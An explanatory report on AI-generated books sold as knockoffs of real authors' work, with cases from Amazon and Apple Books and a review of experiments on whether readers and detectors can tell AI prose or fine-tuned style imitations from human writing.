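# Can buyers tell authorized works from synthetic knockoffs, and what happens if they cannot?

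## What is a synthetic knockoff, and how does it reach a buyer?

A synthetic knockoff is an AI-made work that someone sells, without permission, to profit from the reputation of an existing work or author. An authorized work is published under the true name by its author or someone the author has licensed. Generative AI is software that produces text or images on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a person with no writing experience has been able to produce a book-length text in days. Self-publishing services let that person sell it alongside books from established publishers. Some sellers use these tools to publish books under the name of a known author who didn't write them, or to release a "biography" or "workbook" in the week when a new title is in the news.

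Sham books existed before generative AI. "Scam books on Amazon have been a problem for years," Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, says in Michigan Public's *Authors push back on the growing number of AI 'scam' books* (2024). According to the Guild, scammers used to have to pay human writers, often abroad, but now get the text for almost nothing.

Most of the documented cases come from Amazon, which accounted for half of US book sales by 2019, according to Christianity Today's *Amazon Sold $240K of ‘Liturgy of the Ordinary’ Fakes, Publisher Says* (2019). Its self-publishing arm, Kindle Direct Publishing, takes a text and a cover from the seller, opens a product page, and prints a paper copy only when a customer orders one, so an unsold title costs the seller almost nothing. Bill Johns, a retired cybersecurity consultant, published 445 books this way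 in about a year. He plans the chapters with ChatGPT, has it write them piece by piece because whole chapters come out badly, and asks for revisions where he wants them, according to Kaspersky's *Into the rabbit hole*, which recounts an interview with him by the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill. Sellers like him are probably one reason monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled after 2022 to more than 300,000. FlowingData (2026) reports that figure from two business school professors, and Amazon disputes it.

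Johns sells undisclosed AI text, meaning AI-generated prose that a seller offers without telling the buyer. He publishes it under his own name, and his books would count as knockoffs only if they also exploited somebody else's work or name.

### Three questions that people run together

Complaints about "AI books" tend to mix the questions of whether AI produced the text, whether the person named on the cover wrote it, and whether the rights holder agreed to the sale. The answers can vary independently, and a buyer may care a lot about one and hardly at all about another.

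Rie Qudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* won the Akutagawa Prize, a major Japanese literary award, in January 2024. Qudan told a press conference that AI had written about five percent of the novel, according to the interview *Qudan Rie* (2025). But the book names its real author, was published with her consent, and uses no one else's name or work.

Counterfeits of *Liturgy of the Ordinary*, by the Anglican priest Tish Harrison Warren, are close to the reverse case. They used Warren's own text and name and involved no AI, but they were unauthorized. Her publisher, InterVarsity Press, estimated in 2019 that third-party sellers on Amazon had sold at least 15,000 counterfeit copies in nine months, with a retail value of $240,000, compared with 23,000 legitimate copies over the previous year.

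A false name on the cover doesn't by itself make a book a synthetic knockoff either. Franklin W. Dixon and Carolyn Keene, credited with the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew books, never existed. Howey (2026) explains in *Humazon* that the publishing entrepreneur Edward Stratemeyer invented both names, hired writers to produce the books, and sold them under a brand he owned. Howey, a novelist, compares these names with those used by Fractal Enigma, a new AI publisher whose listed authors, he says, do not exist. Its invented bylines follow an old practice, but machines have replaced the hired writers.

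Sometimes a book is clearly authorized and the only doubt is whether AI wrote it. The author of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, first published it herself in February 2025, and Orbit Books later took it on. In mid-2025, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued from its repetitive style that AI had written it. Hachette, Orbit's parent, withdrew the book. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that some people will see the withdrawal as proof, though it may reflect only the publisher's uncertainty. The publisher had a contract with the author and the whole text, which is far more than any shopper has.

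### Kinds of knockoff

The trade site Practical Ecommerce lists at least three ways to fake a book: print a facsimile, sell a similar-sounding title by a different author, or market a book under a known author's name without her consent. Printing a facsimile doesn't require AI, but AI has made the other two much cheaper. Sellers have also added summaries, biographies and imitations of style.

**False use of a name.** In August 2023 the publishing commentator Jane Friedman found five books about writing and selling e-books on Amazon that named her as author, though she had written none of them. She had fairly good reason to suspect AI, because she had often asked chatbots what Jane Friedman would advise, and the opening pages of the fakes read like the answers (Friedman, 2023). When she complained, Amazon asked for a trademark registration number and closed the case because she had none. The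 books disappeared the next day, after she had written about them publicly, and she credited her own visibility. Goodreads, a site where readers rate and list books, had meanwhile added the fakes to her official profile. Friedman minded the false attribution much more than piracy, since a pirated copy at least contains what she wrote.

In August 2025, Eric Topol, a prominent doctor and scientist, found dozens of fake cookbooks and health guides on Amazon carrying his name and image. He reported them several times without result, according to The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated fake books* (2025), and one buyer wrote that they had trusted his name and were disappointed by the contents. Health advice under a false name could do buyers more harm than losing the money they spent on the book.

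Some knockoffs copy a book's title exactly or almost exactly. Days after the technology journalist Joanna Stern's *I Am Not a Robot* went on sale in May 2026, she found ten imitations on Apple Books. One had the same title and was credited to Finn Tech. Another had the same title and was credited to Joana Stern, with one "n". Apple removed them when she complained, but at least three more appeared within a month. Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026) quotes her account. A knockoff can also go on sale before the original. A cat coloring book by the illustrator Andrew Shaffer came out on a February 11, six days after an AI version with almost the same title appeared on Amazon. Friedman, who reported the case, thinks copycats target forthcoming titles because publicity peaks in the first days of sale.

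The Authors Guild hears more about **summaries and workbooks** than about any other kind of knockoff. In early 2024 its foundation's president, Marie Arana, found "summaries" of her history *LatinoLand* on Amazon the day after publication, listed immediately after her own book. The same thing happened to Roxana Robinson's novel *Leaving* and Michael Graetz's *The Power to Destroy*, both published on February 13. Some readers want companion books, and a guide with plenty of its own analysis may be lawful, but the Guild complains that the AI versions add almost no analysis and simply condense the original.

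**Unauthorized biography.** *The Biography of Kashmir Hill* went on sale in August 2025, and Hill, a journalist, learned of it the following summer from a new acquaintance. She reported in the New York Times on July 17, 2026, that its 90 pages mixed easily found facts with remarks that would fit anyone. The book also described her coffee-making ritual at length, although her husband makes the coffee. The credited author, John Crane Miller, had a stock photograph as his portrait and had published biographies of nine other American journalists in the same week. Hill left a review asking to speak to him but got no reply, and soon afterwards all his books disappeared.

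Knockoffs sold as biographies can also come close to pirating their subjects' own books. The Authors Guild reports that the memoirist Stephanie Land bought a 180-page biography of herself, written in the first person under the name Brandi L. Sahlfeld, and found that it reworded nearly every sentence of her book *Maid*. Kendzior (2026) describes a supposed biography of herself that reproduces her own *The Last American Road Trip* nearly verbatim, under the byline of a person who does not exist.

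A synthetic knockoff can imitate one author's style and be sold under another name. In May 2025, readers of Lena McDonald's romance novel *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* found a stray sentence in the third chapter in which a chatbot had evidently written that it had reworked the passage to match the style of the novelist J. Bree. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* confirmed that a copy bought later no longer contained the sentence. Bree's name was never on the cover, and it isn't clear that she lost anything a court would recognize. Without the stray sentence, readers would have had little evidence of the imitation.

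An imitation can copy an author's research as well as their style. In one week in autumn 2025, 13 books on archaeology and ancient history appeared under the name "Blake Whiting." In *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, published in The American Scholar, the journalist Andrew Lawler recognized his own magazine features in them, reshuffled and mixed with other material. The archaeologist Eric Cline, who wrote the popular history *1177 B.C.*, examined Whiting's *1177 BC Revisited* and found no footnotes or bibliography. He called it a rip-off without any cut-and-paste plagiarism, but conceded that it "reads beautifully and is accurate."

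The famous cases come from people with an audience, so they don't show how common synthetic knockoffs are. In one week, the publication Indicator found 517 nonfiction children's books on Amazon that appeared to be wholly or partly AI-generated. Many were biographies of famous people, apparently modeled on successful series such as *Who Was?*. Amazon had removed 198 of them by the time the article ran. Indicator identified the books by glaring cover errors, prolific authors with synthetic portraits, and reviews that looked fake or were scathing. This method would have missed carefully made knockoffs, so the count suggests that such books are easy to find, but it doesn't show how many there are or what share of the whole they make up.

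### What the shopper sees

Someone who hears an author on the radio and searches for the title in an online shop sees a row of small cover images. One writing coach told Christianity Today that a cover now has to work as an image an inch across. At that size, buyers recognize a cover mainly by its color and layout. Stern's imitators copied her blue, yellow and red. The comedian Rhys James found several AI versions of his memoir on Amazon two weeks before its publication in August 2025 and jokingly ranked them by how likely he was to buy one by accident, The Bookseller (2025) reported.

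The author name shown next to the cover may be the real author's, as with Topol, or a near miss. Two jazz books went on sale under the names Frank Gioia and Ted Alkyer, which mix up the names of the jazz writer Ted Gioia and the magazine editor Frank Alkyer. The name may also be one nobody has heard of, but that doesn't show the book is a knockoff, because most first-time authors are unknown too.

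Buyers can tell little from the price, because knockoffs cost roughly as much as real books. Most of Stern's knockoffs cost $9.99, and a few went as high as $20.99. Hill's biography was $26.99 in hardcover. Whiting's hardbacks were $28.99, and the e-books were $7.99.

Buyers can also read a free sample if the shop offers one. Friedman needed only the first pages to recognize the imitation, but she was reading text presented as her own and had spent hours with the tools, advantages an ordinary shopper lacks.

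Reviews are little help to the first buyers of a new title, because few readers have written any yet. Friedman's fakes had none, and Hill's biography had none until she wrote one. Whiting's had warm reviews from readers who seem not to have known that no such historian existed. Sales rank is based on purchases, regardless of what buyers thought of the book. An AI-generated biography of the activist Charlie Kirk, on sale since February 2025, became an Amazon best seller after he was killed that September, according to Hill, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. Amazon took it down after dozens of scathing reviews, but by then it had probably sold thousands of copies.

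The store's own ads and recommendations can also promote knockoffs. Some of the children's books on Indicator's list were tagged "Sponsored," which marks a paid advertisement. Good e-Reader, citing the Guardian, reports that Amazon emailed one memoirist a recommendation for a fake biography of him.

The page does not show shoppers who runs the account, which Amazon treats as confidential, or whether anyone gave permission. Sellers must tell Amazon if AI produced the text, but Amazon does not pass the answer on to customers. A suspicious shopper can search for the author's other work, as librarians do when they vet new titles. FlowingData (2025) quotes a librarian who worries when she finds 30 books, all from the last two years and none with a review. The search takes a few minutes, and shoppers need a reason to be suspicious to think of doing it.

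A buyer who finds the genuine listing can still receive a counterfeit. Amazon lets several sellers offer the same title on one page and makes one of them the default for the "add to cart" button. In Warren's case, a counterfeiter undercut the publisher's price and sold enough copies to become the default seller, so customers who clicked the button received the fake. InterVarsity Press noticed only when a reader complained about the condition of her copy. It warned that only a publishing professional comparing printings could identify some of the counterfeits.

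### Experience goods and the two kinds of counterfeit

Economists use the term "experience good" for a product whose quality the buyer learns only by using it. Books are a standard example. A shopper can check a book's length and price beforehand but has to read it to learn whether it is good. A refund can make up for some of the loss, but not for the time spent reading.

Buyers are even less able to judge authorship. Topol's disappointed buyer had reason to be suspicious, because the book was poor but carried a good name. The reader who enjoyed a Blake Whiting book learned nothing from it about who or what had written it. Economists use the term credence good for something whose worth the buyer finds hard to judge even after use. The idea goes back to Darby and Karni's 1973 paper on fraud, and Market Subwiki's *Credence good* gives health care as an example. A book can be an experience good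 because reading it reveals its quality, and still be a credence good with respect to its origin.

The vocabulary for fakes comes from the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, who built some of the first formal models of the counterfeit trade in the 1980s. *Counterfeit-Product Trade* defines deceptive counterfeiting as the sale of fakes that consumers cannot easily tell from the genuine item, and treats it as a problem of information. Their companion paper on status goods divides counterfeit markets into two types according to whether buyers know the goods are fake. A buyer recognizes a non-deceptive counterfeit, such as a "designer" handbag from a street stall, at the moment of purchase. The distinction depends on the buyer's knowledge, not on the seller's intentions or the quality of the copy.

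For books, the distinction depends on which of the three questions the buyer has got wrong. Someone who orders a book by "Joana Stern" believing it is by Joanna Stern has bought a deceptive counterfeit in the full sense. Someone who buys the Hill biography knows that Hill didn't write it, but may still believe that a man called Miller did some research. A workbook with "unofficial summary" on its cover may not mislead anyone about the author but still conceal that no person wrote it. The same listing can also fool a hurried buyer but not a careful one, which was roughly the point of James's ranking.

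Buyers can usually recognize non-deceptive fakes by a steep discount and an odd place of sale, such as a street stall. A synthetic knockoff is sold in the same shop as the authorized work, on the same kind of page and often at a similar price, so a buyer has to look for signs in the name, the sample or the reviews, and may find none.

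## Can readers tell AI writing from human writing?

Most readers do little better than chance at telling AI prose from human prose, but some people who regularly edit or write with chatbots do far better. The experiments behind both findings hid the cover, the author's name and the reviews, so they measure only what a buyer could learn from the text.

### How the experiments work

In a blind detection experiment, researchers collect texts by people and by a chatbot, remove anything that gives away the source, and ask participants to label each one. Detection accuracy is the share of texts a participant labels correctly. Usually half the texts come from a machine, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, the chance level. A small group can score 60% by luck, so researchers calculate a margin of error and check whether the whole range around the score lies above 50%.

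Accuracy combines how many AI texts a reader catches with how many human authors the reader wrongly suspects. For example, two readers could each judge 30 AI articles and 30 human ones and both get about 58% right. The first reader is right about 58% of each kind. The second catches only five AI articles but labels all 30 human ones correctly, for 35 correct labels out of 60. About four in ten of the articles the first reader labels as AI are human, compared with none of the second reader's.

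Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, recorded the cautious pattern in a professional copyeditor judging articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model. The copyeditor took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. When the researchers told the model to avoid the usual marks of AI prose, the copyeditor identified none of its 30 articles as AI-written.

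Readers who usually answer "human" also look skilled when most of the texts are human. If people wrote 80% of the books in a shop, a customer who assumes every book is human-written is right 80% of the time but identifies none of the AI books.

### Ordinary readers

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI-made text, images or voices. The studies gave 24 results for text, and only two were clearly above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian-speaking readers identified the source of narrative texts 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a partner that might be a machine, and they scored clearly above chance only when the researchers had warned them of this.

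Ramos also looked separately at texts that people use to judge a writer's competence, such as application statements, student essays and academic manuscripts. Average accuracy for these texts, weighted by sample size, was 58%. The judges were often professionals. Seventeen medical school admissions readers were right 56% of the time, and 20 experienced surgeons who read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words were right 54% of the time.

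The review has real weaknesses. Ramos searched a single database, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, and did not calculate a pooled effect because the studies differed too much. Many of the samples were also tiny. Because the margins of error depend on the number of judges, two judges who get everything right still have a margin that reaches down to about 34%, so they cannot count as clearly above chance. This group includes two expert poets who both picked out the AI poem and two raters who caught 97% and 99% of the AI-made statements in applications to a physical therapy program. "Two of 24" therefore understates what some small groups can do. The pessimistic reading holds up better for ordinary readers, because several of the larger studies also found no clear ability to spot AI writing. In one, 151 consumers judging restaurant reviews were right 53% of the time. In another, 600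 online workers could not tell the sources of varied texts apart.

Readers did better in *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, which asked people whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a choice. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but stayed below 75%.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked participants to rate news fragments from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). Fragments from each of six models, some of them small and freely available, averaged between 44 and 55, and human-written fragments scored about the same. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-made, which left very few human ones for comparison, and the models were already old by 2026. The study is better evidence that people found these fragments hard to classify than that they could never learn to tell the two kinds apart.

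### When readers do worse than chance

By 2023, experiments had already found that readers tell AI writing from human writing at rates close to chance. Loth and colleagues cite *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) as one of them. Results below 50% are more interesting, because a large group that was only guessing would score about 50%. Readers who score well below chance have noticed a real difference between the texts but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

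*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers performed below chance at identifying AI-generated poems. The readers rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty, and taking quality as a sign of human authorship helped convince them that a person had written those poems.

Readers may also have trouble telling AI short stories from human ones. In August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published experiments with 1,682 participants, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that participants read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to identify the human one. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in another.

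### Short fiction by established authors

In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) reported a public test of eight very short stories about a demon. ChatGPT generated four. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have together sold around 15 million books, wrote one each. About 3,000 people voted on the first story, and the number fell steadily to 1,129 by the last. Most voters were right about three stories and wrong about three, and the vote was too close to call on the other two. A sizeable majority thought Wurts's story was AI-generated. One of the contributing authors took the test and got four of five guesses wrong.

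Lawrence warned that this was not a rigorous experiment. His readers chose to take part, and eight stories are too few to measure any one person's skill. Someone guessing at random gets six or more right about 15% of the time and all eight right one time in 256, so more than a thousand voters should include about four perfect scores by luck. In *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart*, a user of the forum LessWrong reports a perfect score on what appears to be this test and lists the clues they used. The clues may be good, but one perfect score is weak evidence for them.

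In an earlier round, the voters reached a clear verdict on seven of eight pieces and were right about five. *AI writing results* (Lawrence, 2023) described that round as a cause for worry. Two years later, the voters were right about three of six. The decline is consistent with the models having improved, but it would disappear if one or two stories had gone the other way.

Michael Farrell's *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) used longer texts and a more controlled setting. In Milan, 69 professional translators read three complete short stories in Italian, on paper and without phones or laptops. Alberto Moravia had published one in 1954, and ChatGPT had written the other two. The translators scored each story from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). The average was 4.78 for Moravia's story and 4.22 and 5.61 for the AI stories, which looks like guesswork.

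The individual answers were less random than the averages. Of the 68 translators with valid answers, 11 clearly identified Moravia's story as human and the two AI stories as machine-made. Another nine made the opposite judgment just as clearly, so the two groups nearly cancelled out in the averages. Farrell puts the chance of 11 or more people succeeding by luck at about 2.5%, assuming the translators considered it possible that all three stories were AI-made. If they assumed that at least one was human, the chance rises to 13%, so the evidence of skill is modest. The test was also harder than one with randomly chosen AI stories, because Farrell had picked the two that most often fooled students in an earlier experiment.

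### Who does better, and why

Russell and colleagues hired freelancers to judge 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from newspapers and magazines. For each one, a chatbot wrote a counterpart with the same title and a similar length. In the first round of 60 articles, four people who didn't use chatbots for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. Their average confidence was four out of five. Five people who regularly used chatbots for writing or editing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI.

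A majority vote of those five experts got only one of the 300 articles wrong. The experts stayed accurate when a model paraphrased the AI articles sentence by sentence, and when the researchers gave the model a list of the experts' own clues and told it to avoid them.

These figures come from an unusually skilled panel. After one daily user did very well in a pilot, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people with experience of editing AI text and tested them on five especially hard articles. Five passed, and four of those then correctly identified at least 54 of the 60 first-round articles, so six of the ten did not qualify. The first-round results also overstate the panel's skill, because the researchers used those same articles to choose it. Averaged over all five rounds, an individual expert caught about 87% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 6% of the human ones as AI.

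Experience with AI prose seems to matter more than general skill with language in recognizing AI writing. Farrell found no link between success and education, age or years of experience as a translator. In the Villanova experiments, experience with AI systems helped, but familiarity with fiction made no difference. Russell's good judges had spent a lot of time reading and correcting AI prose. Using a chatbot often may not be enough, since one of the poor judges used several every day, but not for writing.

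That practice taught them which clues to trust. The experts relied most often on particular words that chatbots overuse, then on repeated sentence patterns, such as lists of exactly three items. They also checked whether every quoted person spoke in the same voice. One noticed how often the same names came up. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The inexperienced judges treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, but the human articles had more. Correct grammar and emotional tone also often misled Farrell's translators. Evenly built sentences and contradictions in the plot were the most reliable signs, and some translators spotted phrasing carried over from English.

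Experts learn to recognize the writing patterns of particular models, so their skill may not transfer to others. One of Russell's experts had used only ChatGPT. On articles by Claude, Anthropic's model, this expert's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and the false accusation rate rose from zero to 30%. The other four experts did well, but all the models in the study date from 2024, and newer models write differently.

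Readers also do better when they know to look for AI writing. In the chat experiment that Ramos reviewed, participants were right 85% of the time when told that their partner might be an AI, and 52% of the time when not told. But the sample was only 21 people, and a suspicious person in a live conversation can ask probing questions, which a reader of a book can't do.

In a second study, *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave the same three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library, without warning them about AI, and asked only how much they liked them. Just one mentioned AI, and she correctly identified both machine-made stories. She taught French at a university, regularly checked student work for AI, and was probably one of the two participants who already knew about Farrell's research. None of the others remarked on the odd English-style phrasing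 that some of the translators had noticed. Shoppers are more like the library readers than the translators, because a book's page carries no warning that a machine may have written it.

Practice within an experiment seems to help briefly. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy improve over the first 15 to 20 fragments and decline after about 30, when tired participants increasingly called everything fake. This finding needs checking because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Each participant reportedly judged at least five fragments, but 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is only about two each. Formal training has helped little so far. Farrell reports that only two of 23 translation students could identify the AI texts after preparatory training, and that in a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues, training raised untrained judges' accuracy only to about 55%.

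### What a suspicion is worth

A reader's accuracy in a balanced experiment doesn't show how often their suspicions will be right in a shop, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of books on offer that are AI-made.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 books and AI produced 200 of them. A reader who judges both AI and human books correctly 58% of the time will suspect 116 of the 200 AI books, but will also wrongly suspect 336 of the 800 human books. About 26% of the 452 suspected books are therefore AI-made, compared with 20% of books picked at random.

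| Reader | AI books suspected (of 200) | Human books suspected (of 800) | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced judge in Russell and colleagues | 113 | 414 | 22% |
| Reader who is right 58% of the time | 116 | 336 | 26% |
| Average expert in Russell and colleagues | 174 | 45 | 79% |

The reader with 58% accuracy learns just as little when a book seems human-written. Of the 548 books this reader judges human-written, 84 are AI-made, so the chance that such a book is AI-made falls only from 20% to 15%.

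The 20% share is an assumption, and a lower share would make every suspicion less reliable. If AI wrote 5% of the books, only about 7% of the ordinary reader's suspicions would be right, and slightly under half of the average expert's.

These errors mostly hurt human authors. A shopper with 58% accuracy who refused to buy any book that seemed AI-written would reject 336 of the 800 human-written ones. Lawrence's voters did much the same to Wurts, an experienced novelist, only because the writing style struck them as artificial.

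### From an excerpt to a whole book

Most of these experiments use texts far shorter than a book. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) argues that its excerpts of up to 450 words isolate the voice and style a writer must keep up over a longer work. That is reasonable for style, but it doesn't cover plot, memory for detail or the development of an argument, where a machine has more chances to make mistakes as the text gets longer.

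Lawrence chose very short fiction because he thought AI was at its best there. He believes the human authors would have won completely if enough people had read eight novellas of 20,000 words, but he didn't test this, and the prediction dates from August 2025. Farrell switched from excerpts to whole stories because he expected contradictions to be easier to spot in longer texts. The share of successful judges rose from 9% among students reading excerpts to 16% among translators reading whole stories, but he had also changed the participants, the number of texts and the training, so length may not be the cause. More text doesn't always help, since surgeons who read 2,500-word manuscripts were right 54% of the time.

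Short passages also change how people read. In focus groups of seven people after Asano and Bastos's experiment on Japanese fiction, several participants said that, unlike in their normal reading, they had paid more attention to wording and scene changes than to the overall theme. A test that uses excerpts may therefore fail to identify readers who would notice that a whole novel lacks substance.

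The short tests are still closer to a buyer's situation. A shop's free sample is normally the opening of the book, so buyers can read some of the prose but must pay before they can check the later chapters for signs of AI writing, such as a plot that contradicts itself.

Participants in the experiments usually know that some of the texts are AI-made, which makes their task easier than that of shoppers, who usually don't know this. In other ways the experiments are harder. Researchers take care to produce clean AI text, and Farrell deliberately chose his hardest examples, whereas sellers of knockoffs are often careless, like the one who left a chatbot's remark in the third chapter of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*. Shoppers can also check an author's other titles or notice a name with one letter missing, and for poorly made knockoffs those clues may help more than any judgment of style.

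## Can readers or software tell an imitation from the author?

Spotting a knockoff may be a narrower problem than telling human prose from AI prose, because the knockoff imitates one author, whom the buyer may have read before. In the main experiment on imitated voices, trained readers preferred AI imitations to human ones once a model had been trained on the author's books, and a leading AI detector missed nearly all of those AI texts. But no reader had to pick out the author's own writing, as a buyer would need to.

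### The contest over 50 authors' styles

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They compared AI models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programs in creative writing. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and imitated the voice of one of 50 authors, among them Han Karg, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content the excerpt should follow. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

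The researchers produced AI imitations in two ways. For all 50 authors, they gave the instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three people imitated each author, which made 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o. They bought the author's complete works as e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Then they trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the contest drew on. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of that author.

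The judges were the 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from the US and UK. None knew which excerpt came from a machine. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt in each pair. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to its voice.

| Kind of AI excerpt | Judges | Odds ratio for style (share choosing AI) | Odds ratio for quality (share choosing AI) |
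|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Expert | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Prompted | General | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned | Expert | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio of 1 means that judges chose the AI and human excerpts equally often, and a higher number favors the AI. The figure of 8.16 is easy to misread as "eight times as often." In 100 judgments, the experts chose the AI excerpt about 74 times and the human one 26 times. The odds of choosing the AI were therefore 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human were 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing 2.8 by 0.35 gives roughly 8. The AI excerpt won a little under three times as often as the human one. (The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuned models; the same arithmetic yields the others.)

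General readers strongly preferred fine-tuned AI on average, but they disagreed widely with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for the same length. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw text into a coherent novel, which a seller of knockoffs may skip.

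The models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon named Tony Tulathimutte as a writer whose voice the model struggled to capture. He suggested this was because Tulathimutte has published few books and because his humor and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy. The humor seems the more likely reason, since the amount of training text made no noticeable difference across the authors.

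### What the judges did not compare

Both excerpts in every pair were imitations, so the experiment shows that a fine-tuned GPT-4o usually came closer to an author's voice than another talented writer did, not that readers mistook its work for the author's. Someone who has read all of Atwood might have rejected both excerpts as imitations. The style judges could also compare the excerpts with a real passage, which is easier than judging from memory.

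The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, and the models date from 2024. Dhillon is fairly confident that the models could also imitate an author's voice in longer work, but he expects plot, pacing and consistency to be harder. His team is now studying long-form prose.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reported judgments by the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. The writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. The study is a companion to the larger experiment and used the same writers and task, so it can't count as an independent replication. It also includes interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

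Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a March 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. The quiz supports the finding that general readers often like AI prose, but liking a passage is different from believing a particular author wrote it.

### Tests with the author's own words

The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her books. She showed friends a mixture of her passages and the model's. The novelist Karan Mahajan, who has known her and her writing for decades, couldn't tell them apart, though a mutual friend had expected him to do much better than the others. Vara and Mahajan discuss the result in Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*.

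Unlike the large experiment, this test included the author's genuine text. Some of the passages came from a novel that Vara had not yet published, so the model could not have memorized them. But the test is an anecdote about a few friends, and Vara deliberately made it harder by choosing some passages of her own that she thought could pass for AI. Lit Hub's introduction to the conversation describes creative writing students as preferring AI imitations to "the writers themselves," but the published experiment did not make that comparison.

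Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used software to judge imitations by newer models. They gave six models three genuine reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers and asked for a new review in the same style. The software places texts by the same person close together, and an imitation succeeded if it was close enough to the genuine reviews to fall within the cutoff that separates one person's reviews from another's. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and the other five models between 0% and 2.5%. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. About 700 of its sentences under each kind of prompt exactly matched a genuine one, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same customers.

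These models had only a prompt and a few samples, so their failure fits the 2025 result that prompting alone produces weak imitations. No people judged the reviews, and a program that compares writing habits may detect differences that a reader would miss. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier studies in which readers failed to notice that a machine had imitated a particular person.

A general-purpose chatbot can now recognize the work of some famous authors without being given samples of their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 newly published stories and asked who had written them. It named the author of every story by a writer with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile. It identified the author of only about 14% of stories under 500 words.

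A good forgery can fool a model that has that skill. The same researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write short comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then asked the model who had written them. Among the users whom the model knew well and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the target in 45% of cases. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, and a reader might not have agreed with its attributions. Still, software attributing a text to the expected author does not prove that the author wrote it.

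### How AI detectors work, and why fine-tuning defeats them

Most detection software tests only whether a machine wrote the text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) describes three main approaches. Watermarking requires the model's developer to build a hidden statistical pattern into the output, which paraphrasing can damage. Zero-shot detectors need no training examples and instead measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because AI text tends to use likely words. Supervised classifiers are trained on large collections of labeled human and AI texts. Pangram, the detector used in most of the recent studies, is a trained classifier that splits a long text into windows and labels each one.

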